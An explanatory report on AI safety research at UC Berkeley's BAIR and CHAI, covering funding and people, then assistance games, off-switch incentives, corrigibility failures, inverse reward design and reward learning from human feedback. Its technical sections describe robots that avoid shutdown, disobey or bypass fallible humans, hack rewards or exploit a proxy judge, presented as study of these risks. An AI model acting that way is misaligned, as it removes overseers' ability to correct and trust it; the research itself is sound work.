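# Berkeley AI Research (BAIR) and safety-relevant research at UC Berkeley, 2016 to 2025

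## BAIR, CHAI and the Bay Area safety community

The Berkeley AI Research (BAIR) laboratory brings together researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, in machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing, planning and robotics. Most of them work on making AI systems more capable. From 2016, a smaller number also worked on AI safety, including how to give a machine the objective people want it to have and how to keep it reliable in conditions its designers did not foresee. Some of this work was done at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell launched at Berkeley in August 2016, and the rest came from individual professors' groups.

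### The laboratory and its industry program

BAIR was operating by 2016, when the roboticist Pieter Abbeel became a co-director. Several people are credited with founding it. Trevor Darrell founded the lab and still co-leads it, according to *Trevor Darrell*, a speaker biography from the Embedded Vision Summit. Facebook AI (2019) described Jitendra Malik, who was also a research director at the company, as a founding director. Anca Dragan helped found the lab and has served on its steering committee, according to CHAI's *Our People*.

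According to an early description in Robohub's *BAIR Blog*, the lab had over two dozen faculty and more than a hundred graduate students. By November 2020, BAIR had over 30 faculty, 200 graduate students and postdocs, and a new 27,000-square-foot facility on the top floor of the university's Berkeley Way West building.

Part of the money for that growth came from companies through a membership scheme, the BAIR Open Research Commons, which dates from early 2019. Wave Computing, an AI hardware company, announced in March 2019 that it was joining Amazon, Facebook, Google and Samsung on the advisory board (*Wave Collaborates with UC Berkeleys BAIR Open Research Alliance*, 2019). Alibaba and Microsoft had joined by November 2020, and Clarifai, another AI company, was still advertising its new membership in late 2024.

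Member companies pay a fee to run joint projects with Berkeley students and professors. The students lead the design of each project, and their home department has to approve the research before it starts. BAIR expects participants to publish the results and release the code, and the company and the university share the intellectual property equally. Companies can also place visiting researchers in the lab, in shared spaces that BAIR named "lablets". Malik said that each project with Facebook needs a student, a Facebook researcher and a Berkeley professor, and goes ahead only if all three want it. Facebook planned up to eight such projects a year for five years, in areas including robotics, computer vision, reinforcement learning and computational linguistics. Because every project needs a willing partner inside a company, the program probably favors subjects that companies already study,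 though its terms don't rule out safety research.

### The people and the basic ideas

Six Berkeley researchers come up repeatedly in the history of this work. Darrell works on computer vision. He and his colleagues created Caffe, a deep learning framework that many vision researchers adopted after its release in 2014. Abbeel, a professor at Berkeley since 2008, develops ways for robots to learn from demonstrations and from trial and error. Sergey Levine also works on robot learning, especially how robots can improve from large amounts of experience. Dragan runs the InterACT Lab, which studies how robots and other AI agents can work with and around people. Jacob Steinhardt, in the statistics department, studies how to make machine learning systems reliable and align them with human values. Dan Hendrycks built tests of how models handle unfamiliar inputs during his doctorate at Berkeley, then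 co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco.

Four ideas recur in their safety work. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the *reward function* is the rule that gives each outcome a number. BAIR gave the example of a robot waiter that earns one point for every dish it serves, with more for quick service. If the rule leaves out the vase by the table, the robot has no reason to walk around it. The rule a designer writes down is called a *proxy reward* because it stands in for what the designer wants and may differ from it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. In *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the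 system watches someone behave and works out which reward function would explain the behaviour. If a person heads for the coffee machine every morning, for example, it would infer that the person likes coffee. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. A program that has learned the video game Breakout will struggle if the look of the screen changes, much as a person who learned to drive in Los Angeles will struggle in a first snowstorm.

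### Where CHAI ends and BAIR begins

This research is hard to divide between BAIR and CHAI. Abbeel and Dragan were founding co-investigators of CHAI while also helping to run BAIR. Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director, has also served as BAIR's head of strategic outreach. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, places CHAI "at" BAIR on its page *Mark Nitzberg*, which is a little too simple. Open Philanthropy, CHAI's main early funder, named eight investigators in 2016, and four of them worked at other universities: Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. A fifth, Tom Griffiths, was a Berkeley psychologist who later moved to Princeton.

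The papers also have ties to both BAIR and CHAI. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, wrote the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) with Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. CIRL is a game in which a robot has to find out what a human wants. All four listed their affiliation as the department of electrical engineering and computer science, not BAIR or CHAI. A first version of the paper circulated in June 2016, two months before CHAI launched. The acknowledgments in the group's 2016 and 2017 papers name CHAI, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology), Berkeley DeepDrive and others. Darrell co-leads DeepDrive, an industrial consortium, so the funding for CHAI's best-known idea came partly from a source tied to BAIR.

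The overlap also ran in the other direction. When Microsoft Research advertised its membership of the Commons, it quoted Berkeley professor Dragan on a shared "passion for responsible, human-focused AI". Comparing the two institutions by papers or dollars would therefore be close to arbitrary, and grants to named people are easier to follow.

### Who paid for the safety work

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It gave CHAI its founding grant and then funded Berkeley faculty directly.

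| Year | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | CHAI, under Russell | $5,555,550 over five years | Launch of the center |
| 2017 | Levine and Dragan | $1,450,016 over four years | Badly specified objectives in robots |
| 2018 | Abbeel and Aviv Tamar | $1,145,000 over three years | Generative models for robustness and interpretability |
| 2019 | Steinhardt | $1,111,000 over three years | Robustness, value learning, combining people's preferences |
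| 2025 | InterACT Lab, under Dragan | $775,000 | AI agents that work with and around people |

The four grants to faculty come to $4,481,016, a little less than the founding grant alone.

These sums are modest for a large laboratory, and they did not cover everything even at CHAI. Russell estimated that the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later on. Spread evenly, the founding grant provided $1.1 million a year, which was between half and three quarters of his first-year estimate and about a sixth of the later one.

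Most of the money paid for people's time. Under the 2017 grant, Levine and Dragan were each to spend about 20% of their working time on safety, with help from four graduate students. Abbeel and Tamar were to use the next award to pay PhD students and summer undergraduates, according to *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money. Steinhardt's grant was also for funding students, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*.

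*UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy's account of its 2017 grant, lists the first aim as encouraging leading researchers to work on alignment and safety, so as to build a pipeline of young researchers. Technical progress is the second aim. Open Philanthropy funded CHAI for similar reasons. It expected a well-funded center at a major university to make safety a normal part of machine learning, and its staff had the impression that successful attempts to build a field very often included new academic centers. They also thought Russell was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic they knew of.

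In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers. By the spring of 2018, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, the center had hired an assistant director and its first research scientist and had scheduled its second annual workshop. Those are signs of a working institution, but they don't show whether CHAI reached the forecast level of spending.

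The pipeline of students into safety research is easier to see. Adam Gleave arrived at CHAI as a doctoral student in 2017, worked on how to specify and compare reward functions, and went on to found FAR.AI. Hadfield-Menell now leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT. It is much less certain whether the grants drew in senior researchers who would otherwise have stayed away. Russell's views were the reason for the CHAI grant, so the grant can hardly have produced them. Dragan has traced her interest back to graduate school. In the abstract of her 2025 talk *What to optimize for*, she recalls an early intuition that choosing what to optimise was a deeper and harder question than how to optimise it. In her case the money seems to have paid for students and time to pursue an interest she already had. Levine is perhaps the better test, since his main subject was and remains robot learning.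 His two students in BAIR's 2026 graduating class both describe their research as making robots learn better and do not mention safety.

CHAI would probably not have opened in 2016 without Open Philanthropy's grant. Russell did not plan to announce a center without substantial new funding, and Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else who was likely to provide it soon. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described the grant as the center's primary funding. A donor in this position shapes a field without giving orders, because researchers who need money propose work that the donor is likely to want. The donor can also have close ties to its grantees. Steinhardt, for example, has both worked for Open Philanthropy and received its money, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt*.

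Some facts weigh against the worry. Open Philanthropy left Levine and Dragan free to change their focus during the grant. Russell had other support in 2016, including about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, although most of that money was already allocated or soon would be. In 2023, Steinhardt won a fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, a separate philanthropy. Professors with labs in BAIR could also return to better-funded work on capabilities, which gave them some independence from any safety funder. But the public explanations of the CHAI grant and the 2017 grant are the funder's own, and Berkeley staff reviewed both before publication, so neither is an outside judgment of the arrangement.

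### Ties to the organisations nearby

Some of the money reached Berkeley indirectly, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that hires people on behalf of university research groups. BERI exists because universities are slow to spend money on support staff. The mathematician Andrew Critch took leave from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older Bay Area safety organisation, to help launch both BERI and CHAI, and in March 2018 became CHAI's first research scientist. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*, which covers a grant of $403,890 in July 2017, lists web development and event coordination as examples of help already given and mentions research engineers as a later possibility.

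The arrangement continued, and CHAI has listed a BERI employee among its staff as an executive assistant to Russell. Open Philanthropy has also given BERI $59,400 for Dragan's InterACT Lab and $30,000 for Hadfield-Menell's group, which was by then on the East Coast.

The links to AI companies began early. Abbeel was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, and for part of that time he also held posts at BAIR and CHAI. He has kept his Berkeley professorship but moved most of his outside work to Amazon, which hired him and the other founders of his robotics company, Covariant, in August 2024. In December 2025 Amazon put him in charge of its large language models. Levine still supervises Berkeley students and co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence, but neither his role there nor Abbeel's at Amazon is a safety role.

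Anca Dragan is on leave from Berkeley to head AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, where her teams are responsible for the safety of the current Gemini models and for preparing for more capable ones. According to her biography in Underline's *Anca Dragan*, this work aims to help models understand human preferences better and to give people good information for overseeing them, which is close to the aims of her Berkeley lab. The biography also lists former students who are now faculty at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Princeton, and others who work at DeepMind, Waymo and Meta. Her move is the clearest case of someone from this community taking charge of safety for a leading commercial model, and it also took one of CHAI's founding investigators away from day-to-day university work.

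Steinhardt and Hendrycks went into nonprofits. Steinhardt is co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, which MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt* describes as a nonprofit research lab that builds open technology for understanding frontier AI systems. He remains an associate professor at Berkeley, according to Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt*. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety has a broader remit that includes public advocacy as well as research. Darrell has stayed closest to Berkeley. He still co-leads BAIR and the Commons, and his outside roles are mostly with computer vision start-ups.

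### A minority interest

Safety has remained a small part of BAIR's work, although the lab's early description of itself listed "human-compatible AI" as one of several themes that cut across its main fields. Of the nine most recent research posts on its blog as of June 2026, two bear directly on safety (BAIR, 2026). One is about tracing which parts of an input drive a language model's answers, and the other is about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. The remaining seven cover topics such as robot planning, protein design and faster reasoning.

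Safety is also a minority interest among BAIR's recent graduates. BAIR (2026) profiled 37 people finishing their doctorates. One, Niklas Lauffer, a student of Russell and Sanjit Seshia, names AI safety as a focus and is going to Google DeepMind. A generous count would also include people who audit or interpret models, study the harms that language models do to different users, or work on safe autonomous vehicles. The total would then be about eight, still under a quarter. Russell's other student in the class studied how to improve reasoning in large language models and is joining OpenAI. One year's profiles are a small sample, and graduates looking for work have reasons to describe themselves in terms that employers like, but the imbalance is too large for either to explain it.

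Concern about AI risk has spread further through the faculty than research on it has. In "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors warned that safety research was lagging behind capabilities. They urged technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Five of the 25 authors were Berkeley professors: Abbeel, Darrell, Dragan, Russell and the computer security researcher Dawn Song. Most of what Abbeel's and Darrell's groups publish is about making machines see and act better. Levine and Steinhardt, who had both received Open Philanthropy funding for safety research, did not co-author the paper.

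## Machines that must infer what people want

A designer who writes a proxy reward for a machine to maximise needs to get the proxy right the first time. From 2016, a Berkeley group around Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan studied machines that instead maximise a reward function they cannot see and have to learn about from people. The early papers are theory and small simulations. In 2025, the group built its first assistant of this kind that helped real people with a fairly complex task.

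### One reward, two players

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the CIRL game as having a set of world states, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after both have acted. A parameter θ (theta) represents what the human values. The starting state and θ are drawn from a probability distribution that both players know. Both players see the state and each other's actions, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Both try to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Later papers call this an *assistance game*.

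In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the robot's objective never changes. If a CIRL robot infers that a person likes coffee, it uses that information to serve the person better, whereas an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning system might start seeking coffee for itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's *belief*, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible θ. Because θ is the only thing the robot cannot see, the past matters only for what it reveals about θ. If two different histories lead to the same state and belief, the robot faces the same problem and can act the same way. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games with private information, though still hard. The solution assumes that the human and robot can agree on their strategies in advance, which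 the group conceded is infeasible with real people.

Because the robot learns from what the human does, the human has a reason to teach. In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The human makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot watches and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. Its best policy is to act as if θ were the average of its belief, so it makes 50 of each when that average is between 4/9 and 5/9.

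Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects expert behaviour would infer that θ is below 0.5, take 0.25 as the average and make 90 more staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human instead makes one of each, she gets 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51.

Making one paperclip and one staple is the human's best choice when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 to 0.554. A paperclip and a staple together are always worth 1, so this choice gives a total of 1 + 50 = 51 whatever θ is. Making two staples gives a total of 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ), which is less than 51 when θ is above 41/92. Making two paperclips gives 92θ, which is less than 51 when θ is below 51/92. The robot's replies remain correct if it expects the human to play this way,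 since its average estimate of θ is then 0.5 after one of each and about 0.22 after two staples. An expert working alone would have a reason to make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, where all three options tie.

The group also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. One player steered a robot around a grid while the robot used standard IRL to infer where the rewards were. The robot then had to collect reward on its own from a random starting point. In expert demonstrations, the player went straight to the richest spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. For instructive demonstrations, the player gave up some reward to visit other good areas too. Across 500 sampled reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features of the map affecting the reward, the robot estimated the rewards more accurately and lost less reward after instructive demonstrations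 than after expert ones. An algorithm played the human throughout, so the experiment could not show whether people teach this way.

### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* whether uncertainty about the objective would remove that reason. Their robot is considering an action whose value only the human knows. It can act without waiting for the human, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

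Suppose a machine can take an action worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 on average. A human who never errs allows the action only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A human who errs 20% of the time allows a good action 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, so deferring is worth 0.96 − 0.24 = 0.72. If the human errs half the time, her decision carries no information and deferring is worth 0.

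These numbers make deference look especially good because acting at once happens to be worth nothing. The second column of the table below shows the results when the same action is good with probability 0.9.

| Robot's choice | Good with probability 0.6 | Good with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | 1.5 |
| Defer to a faultless human | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Defer to a human who errs 20% of the time | 0.72 | 1.38 |
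| Defer to a human who errs half the time | 0 | 0.75 |

The more confident robot does better by bypassing the human once she errs more than one time in seven.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that deferring to a rational human is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would turn out good or bad. If the human is fallible, the robot's incentive to defer depends on how uncertain it is about the action's value and how closely the human's decisions track that value. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

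Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't fix this. In the group's simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence warranted was more likely to defer but produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. The group also pointed out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in this game. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

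### When the robot's model is wrong

The theorem also assumes that the robot has the right model of what people might want and how they behave. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), some of whom had worked on the theorem, were among the first to question that assumption. *Should Robots be Obedient?* studies a robot that receives a series of orders, infers the human's preferences from them and decides each time whether to obey. When the human makes mistakes, this robot can get better results than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are actually best.

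That is an advantage only if the robot's model includes everything the human cares about. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked some relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did well in the end. Milli and colleagues proposed a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain them. If too many orders look wrong under every set of preferences the model can represent, it is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. A ten-order trial improved results for robots with missing features and did not worsen the others' results in the long run.

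Carey (2017) examined the more basic problem of whether a value-learning robot would still be *corrigible* if its programmers made a mistake, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a paper supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A corrigible robot cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. In the paper's main example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead, so it expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever θ is. An order to shut down only gives it information about θ, so the order does not change its choice.

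The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of games (0.1 × 0.5) and lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other game earned the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6. With a switch that overrides the robot's own choice, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which raises the average to 0.9. But the switch fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which it works. Carey also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward made even a sound robot shut down needlessly, and a reward equal to what the robot would otherwise expect made the outcome depend on trivial gains and losses.

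The trial period doesn't catch every such error either. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one. The human orders the good action every time, and the robot predicts this perfectly, passes the test, and from then on performs the bad action. Carey wanted a shutdown module that was small enough to verify and would work even if the rest of the code was wrong, and thought CIRL could accommodate one.

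Researchers have mostly conceded the point in their replies. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, accepts that a robot with badly specified uncertainty may still resist correction. One contributor to *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an Alignment Forum post, wrote that as far as they knew, the researchers who proposed CIRL had never thought it solved the problem under Carey's assumptions.

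The post describes problems that arise even without a bug. In a game of 100 rounds, a robot that receives a shutdown order in the first round has a reason to stay on, because it may have something better to propose later. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down" removes that reason. People also make more mistakes when they judge long plans, and asking them takes up their attention, so the best robot will sometimes overrule them or act without asking. The post defends CIRL on the grounds that a robot in these situations usually pauses or looks for more information, and is unlikely to go ahead with the plan the human has just rejected. This is somewhat reassuring about a robot with a sound model, but Carey's faulty robot goes ahead with what the human tried to stop.

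Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explained a further objection from MIRI to a wider audience. A CIRL robot defers because it is uncertain, so once it has learned all it can from people, it no longer has a reason to defer. This may do little harm if its conclusions are right, but if its model was wrong from the start, the robot may be confidently mistaken and treat any protest as something it has already accounted for.

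Even with a correct model and a perfectly rational human, a robot may not defer. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave the robot information that the human lacks and found that the best joint strategy sometimes has the robot avoid shutdown. Better communication between the two never reduces their reward, but a limited channel can make the robot defer less. The 2016 theorem is correct, but it doesn't cover all the conditions under which a real off switch would be used.

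### The designer's reward as evidence

A robot can also learn what its designer wants from the reward function the designer writes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that designers try out a proxy reward in particular settings. A proxy that works there is good evidence of what the designer wants in those settings, but weak evidence about anything absent from them. Inverse reward design (IRD) is the problem of inferring the true reward from the proxy and the training setting.

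Let *w* be the true reward, *p* the proxy and *M* the training setting. *V*(*p*, *w*) is the average true reward earned by a robot that follows the proxy in training. The observation model is

P(*p* | *w*, *M*) ∝ exp(β *V*(*p*, *w*))

Designers are therefore more likely to write proxies that produce good behaviour in training, and a higher β means a more skilled designer. The robot uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each candidate *w* given the proxy. Calculating this exactly would require solving a planning problem for every proxy the designer could have written, so the group used approximations. One treats the behaviour the proxy produces in training as expert demonstrations and runs ordinary IRL on it.

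The robot then plans for the worst case. It samples candidate rewards from its belief, scores each step of a route by the lowest reward any candidate gives it, and takes the route with the best total. If the training setting had no lava, candidates that penalise lava fit the proxy as well as candidates that reward it. Steps onto lava are scored by the harshest candidate, so the robot goes around the lava. A robot that maximised the average of the candidates would not be cautious in this way, because planning with the average is like planning with a single known reward.

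The group tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot has to reach a target while preferring dirt to grass. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The group measured how often the robot's route crossed lava. In the two simplest versions, the robot had direct indicators of terrain. One version tested for side effects, with a proxy written without lava in mind. The other tested for reward hacking, with two sensors that agreed throughout training, but in the test one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. In both versions, a robot using IRD crossed lava less often than one that took the proxy literally.

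Two harder versions removed the lava indicator and gave the robot 50 noisy measurements of each cell. In the first, the designer fitted the proxy directly to these measurements, and IRD did about as well as before. In the second, the designer trained a classifier to label cells as dirt, grass or target, then attached rewards to the labels, and every method did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava and was fairly likely to call at least one lava cell a target.

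Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot planning for the worst avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold, as well as bad ones. They thought that asking the designer would work better. The method also has to solve full planning problems, which limits it to small worlds, and it assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum would capture what the designer wanted. This is close to the missing-feature problem that Milli and colleagues found, since IRD can't recover a true reward that is not among its candidates. The model treats designers' errors as simple and independent, and the designers were simulated.

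### Larger games

Computation was the first obstacle to applying CIRL to larger problems. In the original method, the planner chose a complete rule for the human, with one action for every possible θ. With three human actions and six values of θ there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules, and the planner had to combine each with every robot action. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that most of this search is unnecessary. The human knows θ, so once the planner has fixed the robot's future responses, it can calculate her best action directly. It then has to search only over the robot's actions. The same change lets the planner use a model of a human who makes mistakes, as long as her choices depend on each action's value.

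The researchers tested the new method on a cooking game in which the robot doesn't know which recipe the human wants. With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds to solve the game and the new one took 0.11, about 3,500 times faster. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the six-recipe game in 0.31 seconds.

The larger games also showed why teaching matters. Suppose the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. If she ignores the robot, she is equally likely to start a sandwich with meat or bread, and soup with meat, bread or tomatoes. If the robot starts with even odds and sees her pick up meat, it can raise the probability of a sandwich only to 60%. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves more generally that when every good action for the true goal is also good for another goal, a robot can't become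 certain of the goal by watching even a perfectly rational person act alone. In the CIRL solution, the human picks tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich, and the robot understands both signals. The pair always made the right dish, while IRL failed up to half the time. In a small pilot study that they called very preliminary, Malik and colleagues found encouraging signs that people do teach robots this way.

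*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test. The assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft but cannot see the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells with ten block types, which allows about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. The pair gains one point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses one for each block incorrectly placed or removed.

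A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict what the finished house looks like and what the person will do next, and a separate search procedure uses those predictions to choose the assistant's actions. The search procedure is adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess. Working with a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. The best version of the standard algorithm built 7%.

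The assistant also needed a realistic model of a human to train with. The group recorded five people playing 18 games and compared eight models of their behaviour. Models that assumed people act almost optimally predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants, which supports the earlier worries about assuming rationality. The group chose a model that combines planning with imitation of the recorded players.

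In the main trial, 16 people each built the same house five times: once for practice, then once alone and once with each of three helpers, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an experienced human player. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several participants were impressed that the assistant removed the remaining wrong blocks after they had removed one or two themselves.

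The Minecraft trial is good evidence that assistance games can work well beyond toy problems. It doesn't show that they work better than the way companies train chatbots, which is usually imitation followed by learning from people's ratings. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the second stage because single moves in Minecraft are hard to rate. The trial also didn't test the critics' main objection. The game had no off switch, and the assistant never had to cope with a wrong model of what people want, because the scoring rule was correct by design and the goals resembled those in training.

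The group's plan for language models would make those problems harder to avoid. One model would play a user with a hidden task, which the assistant would have to work out through conversation. Another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that fooled the user without completing the task would score badly if the judge detected the deception. But the judge's score would also be a proxy reward, so the assistant would have an incentive to exploit the judge's mistakes.

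## Learning rewards from human feedback, and how it fails

In 2017, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan wanted to know whether the failures that safety researchers had worked out in theory would appear in real robots. In *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, the proposal behind their Open Philanthropy grant, they asked how far robots that learn continuously would exploit simple hand-written goals, and what problems would appear that the safety literature had missed. They also asked how well remedies such as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would work, and whether the failures would be obvious or hidden.

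Levine and Dragan thought that the number of ways to misread a simple reward probably grows exponentially as a robot's surroundings become more complex, so small test worlds could hide the problem. They suggested asking one robot to grasp something fragile and another to deliver a container of liquid, which the robot could make easier but useless by emptying the container first. They also planned to stop a robot or guide it by hand while it worked, to see whether it would learn to get around these interventions. A robot's experience could also distort its behaviour. In one of Levine's earlier experiments, a robot learned early on to pick up rubber erasers and then overwhelmingly preferred them to other objects.

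### Reading a choice as evidence

Learning a reward from people requires a theory of what their behaviour means. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers most of the existing methods. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options. Each option has to correspond to something the robot could do, because the reward function scores the robot's behaviour and can't score a push or a sentence. If *C* is the set of options, *r* is the reward function and ψ(*c*) is the robot behaviour that corresponds to option *c*, then

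P(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(β *r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β *r*(ψ(*c*′)))

where the sum runs over every option *c*′ in *C*. This extends the model of designers in inverse reward design to any kind of choice. Again, a higher β means that people choose high-reward options more reliably, and at β = 0 they choose at random. The robot uses Bayes' rule, as before, to work back from the choice to the reward.

When someone compares two video clips of a robot, the options are the two clips. Suppose β is 1 and the robot assigns equal probability to two reward functions. One scores the first clip 2 points higher, and the other scores the second clip 2 points higher. A person would pick the first clip 88% of the time under the first reward function and 12% of the time under the other. If the person picks the first clip, the probability of the first reward function rises from 50% to 88%. A second choice like this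 would raise it to 98%.

Pressing an off switch is also a choice between two robot behaviours, staying put or carrying on. A demonstration is a choice from everything the person could have demonstrated. An untrodden carpet is evidence of what people want too, because they must have chosen to walk around it. In small experiments, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative feedback to request early on, and that comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

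The weak point is that the robot has to guess which options the person was considering. If someone takes a long route because they don't know about the short one, the robot may infer they like long routes. Jeon and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with a wrong model of people could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

### A push on a robot arm

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues studied a robot that carries a mug too high above a table until someone pushes its arm down. Most robots treat a push as a disturbance and return to their planned path when the person lets go. Bajcsy and colleagues instead treated the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective.

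In the terms of Jeon's formula, the options are all the ways the person could have moved the arm. The function ψ turns each push into a complete path by smoothly bending the rest of the planned route. The robot then updates its objective:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

The features are quantities such as total height above the table, the weights set how much each one counts in the robot's reward function, and α sets the size of the update. If the planned path has a total height of 10, the bent path has 7 and α is 0.1, the weight on height falls by 0.3. The robot then plans a lower path for the rest of the task.

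Ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, tried this on a real arm carrying a cup. They had to get it to keep the cup upright, hold it close to the table or keep it away from a laptop. Each person used both the learning robot and one that gave way to a push and then returned to its plan. With the learning robot, people pushed less hard and for less time, and the arm came closer to the desired behaviour. They rated the learning robot's understanding of the task 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other robot, but did not find it more predictable.

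This published study tested one intervention in Levine and Dragan's plan, guiding a robot by hand, although the paper was already under review when they wrote the proposal. It is good evidence that a robot that learns from pushes saves people effort, but the robot knew in advance which two features mattered, and the researchers told participants what to want. Neither robot could learn to avoid being corrected, so the study did not address the proposal's main worry about oversight. The same four researchers published a 2018 paper on learning from corrections "one feature at a time", and *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) continued the work.

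### Learning from demonstrations

A neural network can learn a reward without a list of features from its designers. In *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), Finn, Levine and Abbeel developed a way to do this on real robots, using costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. When they wrote a cost by hand for putting a plate in a dish rack, the robot moved fast and roughly and cracked a plate. The accident resembles the fragile-object test that Levine and Dragan later suggested.

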